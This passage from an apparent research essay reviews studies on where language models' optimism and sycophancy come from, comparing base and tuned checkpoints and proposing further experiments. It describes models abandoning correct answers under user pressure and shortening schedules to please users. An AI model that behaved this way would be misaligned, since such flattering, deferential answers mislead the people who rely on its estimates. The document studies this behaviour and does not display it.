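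The two causes can also add up. Suppose that before preference training, a model leaves the wait out of half of its schedules because plans conventionally omit it. If raters then give those schedules the same reward advantage of 1 as in the earlier example, with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of an omission by e, raising the share of schedules without the wait from 50% to 73%. Convention would account for most of the omissions and the wish to please for the rest, even though the model could have stated the usual wait throughout.

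## Whether models are already optimistic before post-training

The last example assumed a model that left the wait for registration out of half its schedules before any preference training. Researchers can check whether real models are already optimistic at that stage, because some developers publish the base model as well as the assistant built from it. If the base model is already optimistic, preference training is not needed to produce the optimism. The published comparisons cover stated probabilities and judgements of research proposals, not schedules, and their results differ between model families.

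### What the comparison holds fixed

A base model and the tuned model made from it have the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so if they answer the same prompt differently, the difference must come from post-training. Comparing two developers' assistants can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the assistants also differ in size and pretraining text.

Comparing the base model with the assistant explains only the difference between their errors. Suppose a clinic takes 12 months to open, the base model estimates six and the assistant estimates five. The base model's e is ln(6/12), or −0.69, and the assistant's is ln(5/12), or −0.88. Post-training accounts for the difference, ln(5/6) or −0.18, which is about a fifth of the assistant's error.

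That −0.18 covers everything the developer did after the base model. If the estimate was eight months after supervised fine-tuning, that stage lengthened it (+0.29) and later training shortened it (−0.47). Comparing only the base model and the assistant would show less than half of the later effect. If the assistant's estimate had been seven months, post-training would seem to have reduced the optimism, even though the training after supervised fine-tuning increased it. This could realistically happen, because *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning produced the largest change in sycophancy and similar responses to cues in the prompt.

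### Eleven pairs of models

Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their tuned versions, using the same 60 scenarios as in their main test and asking each question ten times. The models belong to the Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and Mistral (Mistral AI) families. The table gives each model's Skew, which is its stated chance of success plus its stated chance of failure, minus 100. The last column, calculated from the Skew, gives the average of all the probabilities the model stated, for success and failure together.

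| Model | Skew, base | Skew, tuned | Change | Average answer, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | 57 → 55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | 44 → 39 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | 50 → 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | 58 → 51 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | 58 → 50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | 33 → 54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | 47 → 59 |
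| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | 51 → 61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | 48 → 56 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | 41 → 68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 54 → 53 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9. It also rose in the Gemma pair and fell slightly in the Mistral pair.

Neither of the simple explanations fits all of these results. If training text alone made models optimistic, the base models should have positive scores, but five of the eleven are negative, two more are within two points of zero, and the average is −1.5. If preference training generally made models more optimistic, most scores should rise, but six fell and five rose. The Llama and Gemma results fit the preference-training explanation, while three of the Qwen base models already had clearly positive scores.

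Cho and Koshiyama overstate their finding when they conclude that post-training sets the sign of the bias. Bias in the tuned Qwen models ranges from +9.0 to −21.4, and the sign was the same before and after tuning in five of the eleven pairs. Within the Qwen and Llama families, only the direction of the change is consistent.

They also note that the rise is smaller in larger Llama models, mostly because the base versions started from different scores. The smallest Llama rose the most because its base version scored −33.7, but its tuned version has the lowest Skew of the four, so the figures don't show that post-training makes small models especially optimistic.

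### What a low or high Skew means for a base model

A Skew of −33.7 means only that the model's answers averaged about 33, which doesn't by itself show deep pessimism. A model that ignored the scenario and wrote numbers around 33 every time would get the same score. It would give the clothing shop a 33% chance of making its online channel profitable and a 33% chance of failing to, so its answers would not reflect any judgment about the shop.

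Base models are more likely than assistants to write a typical number instead of estimating. Cho and Koshiyama gave their models about 1,000 tokens of instructions and asked for the answer in JSON, a strict data format. Assistants are trained to follow such instructions, but a base model with a billion parameters may produce whatever number usually follows the word "probability" in that kind of file. Some of the change from base to tuned model could therefore come from the model starting to estimate.

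The tuned scores have a similar problem, because the tuned Gemma model gave an average of 68% to whichever outcome the question named, good or bad. If preference training caused this, the model learned something closer to agreeing with the question than to expecting good outcomes. The combined chance of success would cancel any habit of writing high or low numbers, but calculating it requires separate averages for success and failure, and the comparison of pairs gives only Skew.

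### Chance and unreadable answers

If post-training were equally likely to raise or lower Skew, it would raise Skew in all four Llama pairs one time in 16. That figure applies only if a rise was predicted beforehand. Otherwise, the relevant figure is the probability that all four move in the same direction, which is one in eight. For the five Qwen pairs, the figures are one in 32 and one in 16.

These calculations also treat the pairs as independent, although models in one family share much of their training data and their developer's methods. A single feature of Meta's post-training could have affected all four Llama models, so they may amount to little more than one observation. Skew rose in two families and fell in two.

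Unreadable answers are less of a problem than they first appear, except for Mistral. Only 58 to 63% of the answers from the two Llama-3.1 base models were readable. Cho and Koshiyama say that this did not depend on whether the question was about success or failure. Even if it did, the missing answers would need extreme scores to cancel the rise in Skew. With 60% of answers readable, the other 40% would need a Skew of about +52 in the 8B model and about +35 in the 70B model. The highest score in the table is +36.0. The two smaller Llama models, which rose the most, gave readable answers at least 91% of the time as base models.

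For Mistral, only about 11% of the base model's answers were readable. The 2.8-point fall in Skew would disappear if the unreadable answers had a Skew of +4.9 instead of the +8.0 measured in the readable ones, so this pair of models gives almost no evidence about the effect of post-training.

### Weak proposals before and after tuning

Ho and colleagues tested whether post-training explains why models approve weak research proposals. They gave their 1,099 proposals to the base and tuned versions of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The base model rejected 19.0% of the weak proposals and the tuned model rejected 19.2%. The base model accepted 92.5% of the strong proposals and the tuned model accepted 92.8%.

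This is the clearest evidence that a model can be too favourable without preference training. Within the same family, size made more difference than tuning. The 2B model rejected 31.0% of weak proposals, while the 35B model rejected 19.2%. The larger model was better at telling weak proposals from the others, but it also approved more of both.

The two versions differed more when Ho and colleagues instructed them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The base model then approved 1.3% of the weak proposals and 3.4% of the strong ones, while the tuned model approved 10.7% and 17.2%. Ho and colleagues suggest that tuning made the model slightly more robust to pressure from the prompt. But the tuned model was no better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. Its odds of approving a strong proposal were 1.7 times its odds of approving a weak one, compared with 2.7 times for the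 base model, though the base model's ratio is imprecise because it approved only about 28 proposals in all. The tuned model seems to have been more lenient overall, which is a hint that post-training made it more favourable.

The base model's answers also depended strongly on the prompt. Its approval rate for strong proposals fell from 92.5% to 3.4% when the instructions changed. It may have been repeating the verdict that the wording made most likely. If so, the near-tie under the ordinary prompt could be partly a coincidence.

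Alternatively, the base model may have learned to be lenient from the answers of preference-trained assistants, many of which people have posted online since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The base model and its preference-trained version would then be similarly lenient even if the leniency originally came from preference training. A base model whose training text ends before late 2022 would be a cleaner test.

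The proposal test covered only one pair of models from one family, a limit that Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Cho and Koshiyama also found no rise in optimism in Qwen models, but Skew rose in Llama and Gemma, which the proposal test did not cover. A Llama pair would be the obvious next one to test, since Llama 3.3 approved more of the weak proposals than any other model in the main study.

### When the base model determines the effect of tuning

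Cho and Koshiyama suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the model families moved in different directions because their developers rewarded different things. By their account, Llama 3's post-training used DPO with a reward weighted toward helpfulness, whereas Qwen's combined DPO with reinforcement learning on a reward weighted toward truthfulness. Their explanation would support a narrower version of the preference-training argument, in which the effect depends on what developers reward. For Gemma 2, which had the largest rise, they point to a different training step, in which the model learned to imitate a larger conversational model.

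The difference could also come from the base models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the tuning data. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two collections of example requests and answers. Tulu-2 is made up of conversations, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Scores run from −1 to 1, with positive scores indicating a bias in the usual human direction.

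One of the biases was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After tuning, OLMo averaged −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 with Tulu-2 and 0.10 with Flan. Tuning changed both models' scores, but the direction of the change depended on the base model, not the tuning data.

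The usual comparison of a base model with its tuned version doesn't rule out the pretraining text as a cause, even when the base model is neutral, because a bias that appears only after tuning may still depend on something the model learned in pretraining. Llama's rises and Qwen's falls could both depend on pretraining in this way. To find out, researchers would have to tune a Llama base model with Qwen's data and rewards, and a Qwen base model with Llama's.

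Itzhak and colleagues conclude more broadly that pretraining is the main source of models' cognitive biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data, but the grouping was loose. On a measure where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. The controlled experiment also used only supervised fine-tuning, so it did not measure the effect of preference training.

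The conclusion also does not extend to optimism, because the benchmark found hardly any optimistic bias to trace to a source. The four combinations averaged between 0.00 and 0.04 on its test of the planning fallacy, and 0.01 or 0.02 on its test of optimism bias. Repeating the same training with a different seed could reverse the sign of the planning fallacy score. T5 tuned on Flan scored 0.20, −0.09 and −0.01 in its individual runs, and OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored 0.09, 0.09 and −0.16.

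Developers usually release only one training run of each assistant, so part of any difference between a base model and its tuned version may be due to chance. How much Skew varies between runs is unknown, which makes it hard to say whether the 5.6-point change in Qwen2.5-7B would recur in a second run. Changes of 40 or 50 points are less likely to be due to chance.

### The effect of the chat format

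Assistants normally receive a request inside a *chat template*, a fixed layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. A base model normally receives plain text. If researchers compare the two using these usual formats, they change both the training and the prompt.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effects of post-training and the chat template separately. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using three forms of each model: the base model, the tuned model with plain text, and the tuned model with its chat template. For each form, they measured the average gap between the probability a model gave to an answer and how often such answers were right. Averaged across the models, the gap was 6 percentage points for the base models, 19 for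 the tuned models with plain text and 22 with the template. Post-training therefore accounted for most of the increase.

For individual models, the template can matter more. In another test, the researchers asked for a percentage confidence in each of the four possible answers, which is closer to asking for a chance of success. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 17 points in the base model, 21 after tuning and 41 when they added the template. For Llama-3.1-8B, the template reduced the gap from 65 points to 51. Cho and Koshiyama tested these same two models. If they used the template for the tuned versions, as is usual, the prompt's layout could account for an unknown part of the rises of 15.2 and 20.0 points. The gap has no sign, so it can't be converted into points of Skew.

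The template matters partly because it marks whether the user or the model gave an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it, by an average of 18 points when confidence was measured as a percentage. A founder who asks an assistant how likely a schedule is to hold may therefore get a higher figure if the assistant wrote the schedule than if she presented the same one as hers. A base model given plain text has no assistant role, so some of the difference between base models and assistants may come from the assistants' confidence in their own answers rather than from optimism about projects.

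### What an optimistic base model would show

A base model that gives optimistic estimates could be imitating human planners, so its optimism, even if measured perfectly, would not show that the training text lacked information about delays. An experimenter can test for imitation by having the model continue both a founder's business plan for a clinic and a review written after the clinic was completed. If the model gives a completion time of four months in the plan and twelve in the review, the training text did contain information about delays.

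Such a test needs careful wording, because changing who a question is about can have a large effect on the answer. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked assistants how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human", this choice affected the estimates much more than rephrasing the question did. A bare description of a clinic doesn't specify who is writing or who will do the work, and different base models may fill in these details differently.

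Tuning may also change how readily a model uses what it knows. Example answers that list every step of a project could lengthen an assistant's estimates by teaching it to include the wait for registration, which the base model had information about but left out. If preference training then shortened the estimates by less, the assistant would still be less optimistic than the base model. The falls in the Qwen pairs therefore don't show whether preference training made the models more optimistic by rewarding good news, since another part of post-training could have had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

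### A better comparison of checkpoints

No published study seems to have followed a model's estimates of project durations from the base model through each stage of post-training. Garikaparthi compared models' estimates with recorded times, but only for the models' own tasks, and did not trace the errors to a stage of training.

A better study would use every checkpoint that the developer of an open model has released, ideally including one from after supervised fine-tuning and one from after preference training. A shift in optimism between those two checkpoints would be much better evidence about preference training than a shift between a base model and a finished assistant. The OLMo models are good candidates because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data and many of their checkpoints.

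All the checkpoints should receive the same plain-text prompt. It could contain a few records of completed projects, each with a description and the number of weeks it took, followed by a new description with the number left blank. A base model can continue such a list even if it can't follow instructions. The researchers could also read the probability that the model gives to each possible number of weeks and calculate the median, which would avoid unreadable answers. A separate run with the chat template would measure the effect of the format.

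The worked examples could distort the estimates, because a model may treat them as the reference class. If the example projects all took about ten weeks, the model may give a similar figure for the clinic. Testing each checkpoint with some sets of short projects and some of long ones would show how much the examples affect the estimates and whether that effect changes between checkpoints.

Recorded outcomes are necessary for one part of the analysis but not for the other. If a project took A months, the base model estimated B and the tuned model estimated T, the difference between their errors is

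ln(T/A) − ln(B/A) = ln(T/B)

The actual duration cancels out, so researchers can measure how much a training stage shortens estimates on any set of realistic projects, including unfinished ones. They need the actual duration, A, to tell whether the base model was already optimistic and whether a shorter estimate was less accurate. The projects used for this should have finished after the model's training text ends, so that no checkpoint can recall how long they took.

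At each checkpoint, the researchers should also ask how long individual steps take, such as registration with the Care Quality Commission. If the model keeps answering four months but its estimate for opening the whole clinic drops after preference training, the drop could come from a reward for short schedules but not from lost knowledge of registration times. If both answers are already too short in the base model, missing or biased information in the training text is a more likely cause.

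## At which stage of training sycophancy appears

Researchers have compared sycophancy across training stages. These comparisons test an assumption behind the first explanation, that models learn to please during preference training because raters reward it. If a model gives way to users before that stage, the raters can't be the original cause. The studies used factual questions, opinions and personal dilemmas, so they are only indirect evidence about estimates for a clinic.

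### The early disagreement

The first results conflicted. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 Wei and colleagues reported the same tendency in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion parameters or more, and found that instruction tuning strengthened it. That same year, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests, on opinions about language research, with OpenAI's base models. They showed little or no sycophancy, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

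Different definitions of sycophancy can't explain the disagreement, since nostalgebraist reused Perez's questions. The base models came from different developers, who had chosen different training text, and a base model's answers can also depend heavily on how the prompt is laid out.

### Three benchmarks at every main stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models with three to eight billion parameters whose developers publish a checkpoint from each main stage of training. They used three benchmarks. In SycEval, the model answers a question about mathematics or medicine and is then given a rebuttal that names a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of these rebuttals that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The second benchmark, from Perez's work, describes a user's view,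 asks the model which of two positions it supports, and measures how often it sides with the user, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT scores advice on whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Of the three, ELEPHANT comes closest to measuring a general tendency to give pleasing answers, because a model can validate someone who has expressed no opinion.

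| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
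| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The large rise in ELEPHANT scores, 27 to 35 points, came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. Opinion scores also rose over that interval, by 8 to 20 points, though SmolLM3 made most of its gain during *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3 was an exception, because its largest rise on opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

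The base models have the highest scores on SycEval, which may be partly an effect of the prompt. The assistants received the rebuttal as a new message in a conversation, but the base models received a plain document in which the label "Revised Answer:" followed the rebuttal. A model trained to continue documents will probably write a different answer after that label, even if it has no tendency to defer. The base scores on ELEPHANT are also uncertain, because they cover only the coherent replies, which were between 15% and 48% of the total.

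The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training in one case, Tülu 3. The model's opinion score was 34.8 points above neutral after supervised fine-tuning and 42.0 points above after preference training, a ratio of 83%. But the final score was only 19.9 points higher than the base model's, and preference training added 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

The ELEPHANT average also leaves out some of the largest changes. Yang and colleagues tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. During preference training, the share of replies that avoided direct guidance rose from 66% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% in Tülu 3. The share that accepted the poster's premise fell from 88% to 71% in OLMo 3. Preference training can therefore make one kind of pleasing answer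 more common and another less common while the average barely changes. If schedules followed the same pattern, an assistant might question a founder's March deadline more often but become vaguer about the real date.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the tendency in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training produced it to a similar degree, but supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. The number of examples is a poor measure of influence here, because preference training works on the difference between two answers, and in all three model families the preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. The datasets with the highest scores were full of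 words like "pleased" and "glad", so the pattern may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

### How far a claim moves the answer

A count of changed answers mixes the influence of the user's claim with the firmness of the answer. Yao and colleagues separated the two in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, which start from four base models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence that supports one of the options, and read the probability of each option:

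gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the named answer)

push = gap without the sentence − gap with it

When a user names a wrong answer, its log-probability rises relative to that of the right answer. The model switches to the wrong answer only if this push is at least as large as the original gap between the two. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 10%, so the gap is ln(6), or 1.8. A user's claim with a push of 2 makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one. If post-training changes the probabilities to 95% and 0.5%, the gap grows to 5.2, and the same push no longer changes the answer. The post-trained model looks less sycophantic, even though the claim shifts its log-odds by the same amount.

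Real models show much the same pattern. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up 2 to 20 times larger, but raised accuracy on most of the datasets by only a few points. Because of this larger lead, the post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models when the claim was in the prompt with the question, even though the claim did not push them less.

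Claims influenced all four base models, and the size of the influence already depended on who made the claim. A professor's claim swayed the models more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten comparisons of this kind, and in 196 of 200 cases the direction was the same in the base model and the released model trained from it. This is good evidence that deference to a claim begins in pretraining.

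Merely mentioning B as one of the options shifted models toward B at least half as much as the professor's statement did, so much of the effect is not deference. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion multiplied the odds of the named answer by only about 2.7 beyond the effect of a mere mention. Post-training raised this factor to between 7 and 55 in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama-3.1 lineage.

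### A user who hopes, and a user who picks at random

Two of the sentences Yao and colleagues used contain no evidence about the answer. In one, the user hopes for private reasons that the answer is B. In the other, the user picked an option at random and got B. Neither sentence pushed any checkpoint away from B on any dataset.

That result is little evidence of a wish to please, because it held for every sentence in the study, including the bare mention. Yao and colleagues attribute it to priming, meaning that once "B" is in the prompt, the model is more likely to answer "B". A shift toward the hoped-for answer is a sign of pleasing only if it is larger than the shift after a random pick or a bare mention. The ten comparisons that establish the ranking of sources include neither the hope nor the random pick, so the finding that base models defer to claims doesn't extend to hopes.

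Tests of schedule estimates need the same control. If a founder writes that she hopes to open in March, a model may repeat "March" only because the word is in the prompt. Researchers could compare her request with one that mentions March in passing, for example as the month her current job ends.

### Giving way to an objection

The base models behaved differently when the user objected to an answer they had already given. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving an argument or suggesting another answer. They could test only three base models this way, because OLMo-2's stopped answering with a letter after the objection. These three gave up an answer at most 20% of the time, however firmly they had held it, except that Qwen2.5 gave up loosely held answers more often. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely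 held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

Sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 lineage, it was highest at that stage, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo-2, it increased at every stage.

When the user's reply named an alternative answer, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. OLMo-2 abandoned all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up its firm answers less readily than its less firm ones. The Llama-3.1 base model also switched about half the time, however firm its answer was. That model, which is the starting point for Tülu 3, scored 59% on SycEval, where every rebuttal names an alternative. The high SycEval scores of base models therefore conflict less with these results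 than they first appear to.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, disagree with Yao and colleagues about when models become sycophantic. They followed 30 lineages through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Each model read a short account of a moral situation, such as one by someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user disagree. From the rate at which the model then changed its verdict, they subtracted the rate at which it did so after a neutral remark, to allow for verdicts it would have abandoned anyway.

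In most lineages, models yielded to opposing opinions before any post-training. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first pretraining stage, an opposing opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. The developers added text containing instructions in mid-training, and within 2,000 steps of the start of that stage the effect had grown to 59 points. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint, but Apertus 8B hardly did so until supervised fine-tuning. Between the base and final models, the effect typically changed by 11 points, growing in some lineages and shrinking in others.

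The results probably conflict partly because the first answer in this test was written for the model, and a model is less likely to stand by a supplied verdict than by its own answer. The user in this test also usually named the opposite verdict, which Yao and colleagues found to be the stronger trigger. But Huang and Cai also tried bare challenges, and OLMo-3 7B's tendency to give way to those rose during mid-training too. The simplest explanation is that a model learns to give way when it is first trained on many examples of instruction-following. In newer models, that can happen before the checkpoint that developers label the base model.

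Huang and Cai also recorded the questions on which each model changed its answer under pressure, and this pattern formed much later. Meta's own assistant and Hermes-3 both start from Llama-3.1 8B. On the peanut account, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. The researchers also tried to predict how the final Tülu 3 8B model would respond to pressure on each question. After they allowed for its behaviour without pressure, using the model's own checkpoint from preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a different assistant built from the same base removed 19%.

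Post-training can have a large effect on a model's estimates even if the average error stays the same. For example, preference training might make estimates worse for clinics and better for software, but leave them equally optimistic on average. A comparison of checkpoints should therefore report errors for each kind of project as well as the overall mean.

### Evidence for a later origin

Two other studies place the origin of sycophancy after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* counted how often models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that a cue pointed to, such as a user's suggestion or a wrongly labelled example. In four of five model families, the base model switched 0.2% to 3.9% as often as the tuned version. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched in 11 cases, and the tuned version in about 5,950.

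This conflicts with what Yao and colleagues found in some of the same models. When a claim accompanied the question, their base models changed answers more often than the tuned ones. The cue study compares numbers of switches, not rates, so a base model that seldom gave the right letter without the cue would look resistant because it had few correct answers to lose. The cue study's analysis of internal activity fits better with deference that begins before tuning. In the four base models, the user's explicit suggestion left a clear trace, while the other cues left very little.

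*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that preference training can produce sycophancy. The researchers chose 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with 11 different objections. OLMo-3-7B gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO).

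The increase didn't come from raters who liked agreement. For about half of the preference pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, assuming that the larger model writes better. GPT-4.1 judged nearly all the rest. Only 11 examples in the set had a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer to agree in any of them.

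The difference between the two models that wrote the training answers was enough to change how often the trained model gave way under pressure. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to abandon a correct answer under pressure. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on pairs written by these two models, it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

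A short derivation shows why the ratio matters. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the choices is

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that C and R write answer y. In the earlier formula for preference training with β = 1, this multiplies each answer's probability by p_C(y)/p_R(y). Suppose C gives a short schedule 60% of the time, R gives one 30% of the time, and the model in training also starts at 30%. Its odds of giving a short schedule are multiplied by (0.6/0.3)/(0.4/0.7), or 3.5, so it ends at 60%. No judge has looked at the length of a schedule. The calculation covers only the kind of answer that appears in the pairs. The finding of Blank and colleagues is more surprising, because giving way under pressure was almost entirely absent from the pairs and the model learned it anyway.

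Nobody has tested whether optimism about projects passes from model to model in this way. If it does, estimates could become shorter during preference training even though no person preferred a short one. The remedy would then be to choose different models to write the answers, since better raters would not help.

The size of the effect depends on the training recipe and on how the user applies pressure. Blank et al., Yang et al. and Yao et al. all found that preference training slightly reduced the tendency to give way in Tülu 3, whose developers drew their preference answers from many models. For OLMo 3, Blank et al. measured a rise of 20 points, but Yang et al. found a rise of only 3.3 on SycEval. The SycEval rebuttals supply an alternative answer and often arguments for it. OLMo 3 already gave way to 60.5% of them after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the rise from preference training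 may be in responses to users who object without saying much.

### Who wrote the fine-tuning examples

Those who attribute optimistic estimates to the wish to please can reply that supervised fine-tuning also passes on the effects of preference training. Many of the example answers come from assistants that have already been through preference training, so a new model could learn to please by copying them. The new model's own preference training would then add little, because most of the effect would already have come from the examples.

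The datasets give this reply some support. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data for the models they tested, and that their comparison can't detect an influence passed on this way. In a preliminary check, they measured the sycophancy pattern in a collection called Stanford Human Preferences, which scored lower than both the fine-tuning and the preference data for all three models. This is what we would expect if the reply is right, but the collection may also differ from assistants' answers in subject and style.

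Blank and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They took the supervised fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B and trained it further on only the preferred answers, without the rejected ones. The model still gave way to users more often, though the increase was less than half as large as under DPO. A model can therefore pick up some of another assistant's tendency to give way by imitating its answers, even when those answers contain no examples of the behaviour.

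Assistants have influenced base models too. Qwen2.5-7B's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. In the cue study, Qwen2.5-7B was the only one of the five families whose base model followed misleading cues more often than the tuned version, with about 5,580 switches against 3,680. The study could not test whether the use of assistants in pretraining caused this. The same base model also had a Skew of +14.6, and since assistants helped produce its pretraining text, people's writing may not be the only source of that lean.

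Assistant-written text in the training data doesn't explain all the sycophancy that appears before preference training. Perez and Wei found agreement with users in base models from 2022, when there was very little such text to learn from, so some deference must come from what people wrote. Assistant-written text is a stronger explanation for the sharp rises in sycophancy at supervised fine-tuning in models from 2024 onwards. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of one base model on the same requests, one with answers written by people who had never used an assistant's draft and the other with answers from a preference-trained model.

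### Why learning it early does not mean ignorance

Sycophancy that precedes preference training doesn't support the view that models lack knowledge, because most of these tests rule out ignorance. Blank and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, the cue study and SycEval all counted a change only when the model had first given the correct answer without pressure. A base model that drops a correct answer because a professor prefers another one has learned the answer, but it has also learned from its training text that people defer to professors.

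An optimistic schedule could arise in the same way. In the emails and forum threads a base model is trained on, people often go along with a hope that someone has just expressed. If a founder writes that she wants to open in March, the model's most likely reply may be a plan that ends in March. The model would have learned that optimism from its training text, before any rater had seen an answer, but it would still be telling the user what she wants to hear.

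Conversely, an error that first appears during preference training may have nothing to do with what people like, as the transfer from Qwen3-32B shows. Knowing the stage at which optimism appears helps a developer choose which data to examine, but does not establish whether the model lacked the facts.

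## Whether estimates move with what the user hopes to hear

If an assistant shortens a clinic's schedule to please its founder, the opening date it gives should change when only her stated hopes change. Anyone with access to the assistant can run this test without a base model or training records. The closest published test varied who a scenario was about but not what the user wanted. No published study seems to have tested whether a stated deadline or a user's enthusiasm shortens the schedule a model gives.

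### A stranger, "you" or a friend

Cho and Koshiyama reworded their scenarios so that the person in them was a stranger, "you", or a close friend who asks for advice. The score changed by less than two points in the two models they tested. They concluded that this rules out sycophancy and that the bias is intrinsic to the models.

That conclusion is too strong, because none of the three versions includes a stated wish. When a user tells a model "You are in this situation", "you" refers to the model, and the friend asking for advice is the model's friend. The user has nothing at stake in any version. The benchmark's standard instructions also describe the model as an outside observer and tell it to disregard whether an outcome would be good or bad. The comparison would also fail to detect a general tendency to give pleasing answers.

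Skew depends only on the sum of the model's two answers, so it can also stay the same when the model becomes more favourable. If flattery raised the model's estimate of the chance of success from 55% to 65% and lowered its estimate of the chance of failure from 55% to 45%, Skew would stay at +10 and the average of the two answers would stay at 55%.

The models responded strongly to new information. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to each scenario, for example that a startup had kept several customers through multiple contracts, or that its expenses were rising almost as fast as its revenue. Estimates for the encouraging and discouraging versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. A test of whether estimates follow the user's hopes therefore has to keep facts out of the added sentence. If a founder writes that she is excited because her builder always finishes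 early, a shorter schedule may be a reasonable response to what she said about the builder.

### Warning the model about optimism

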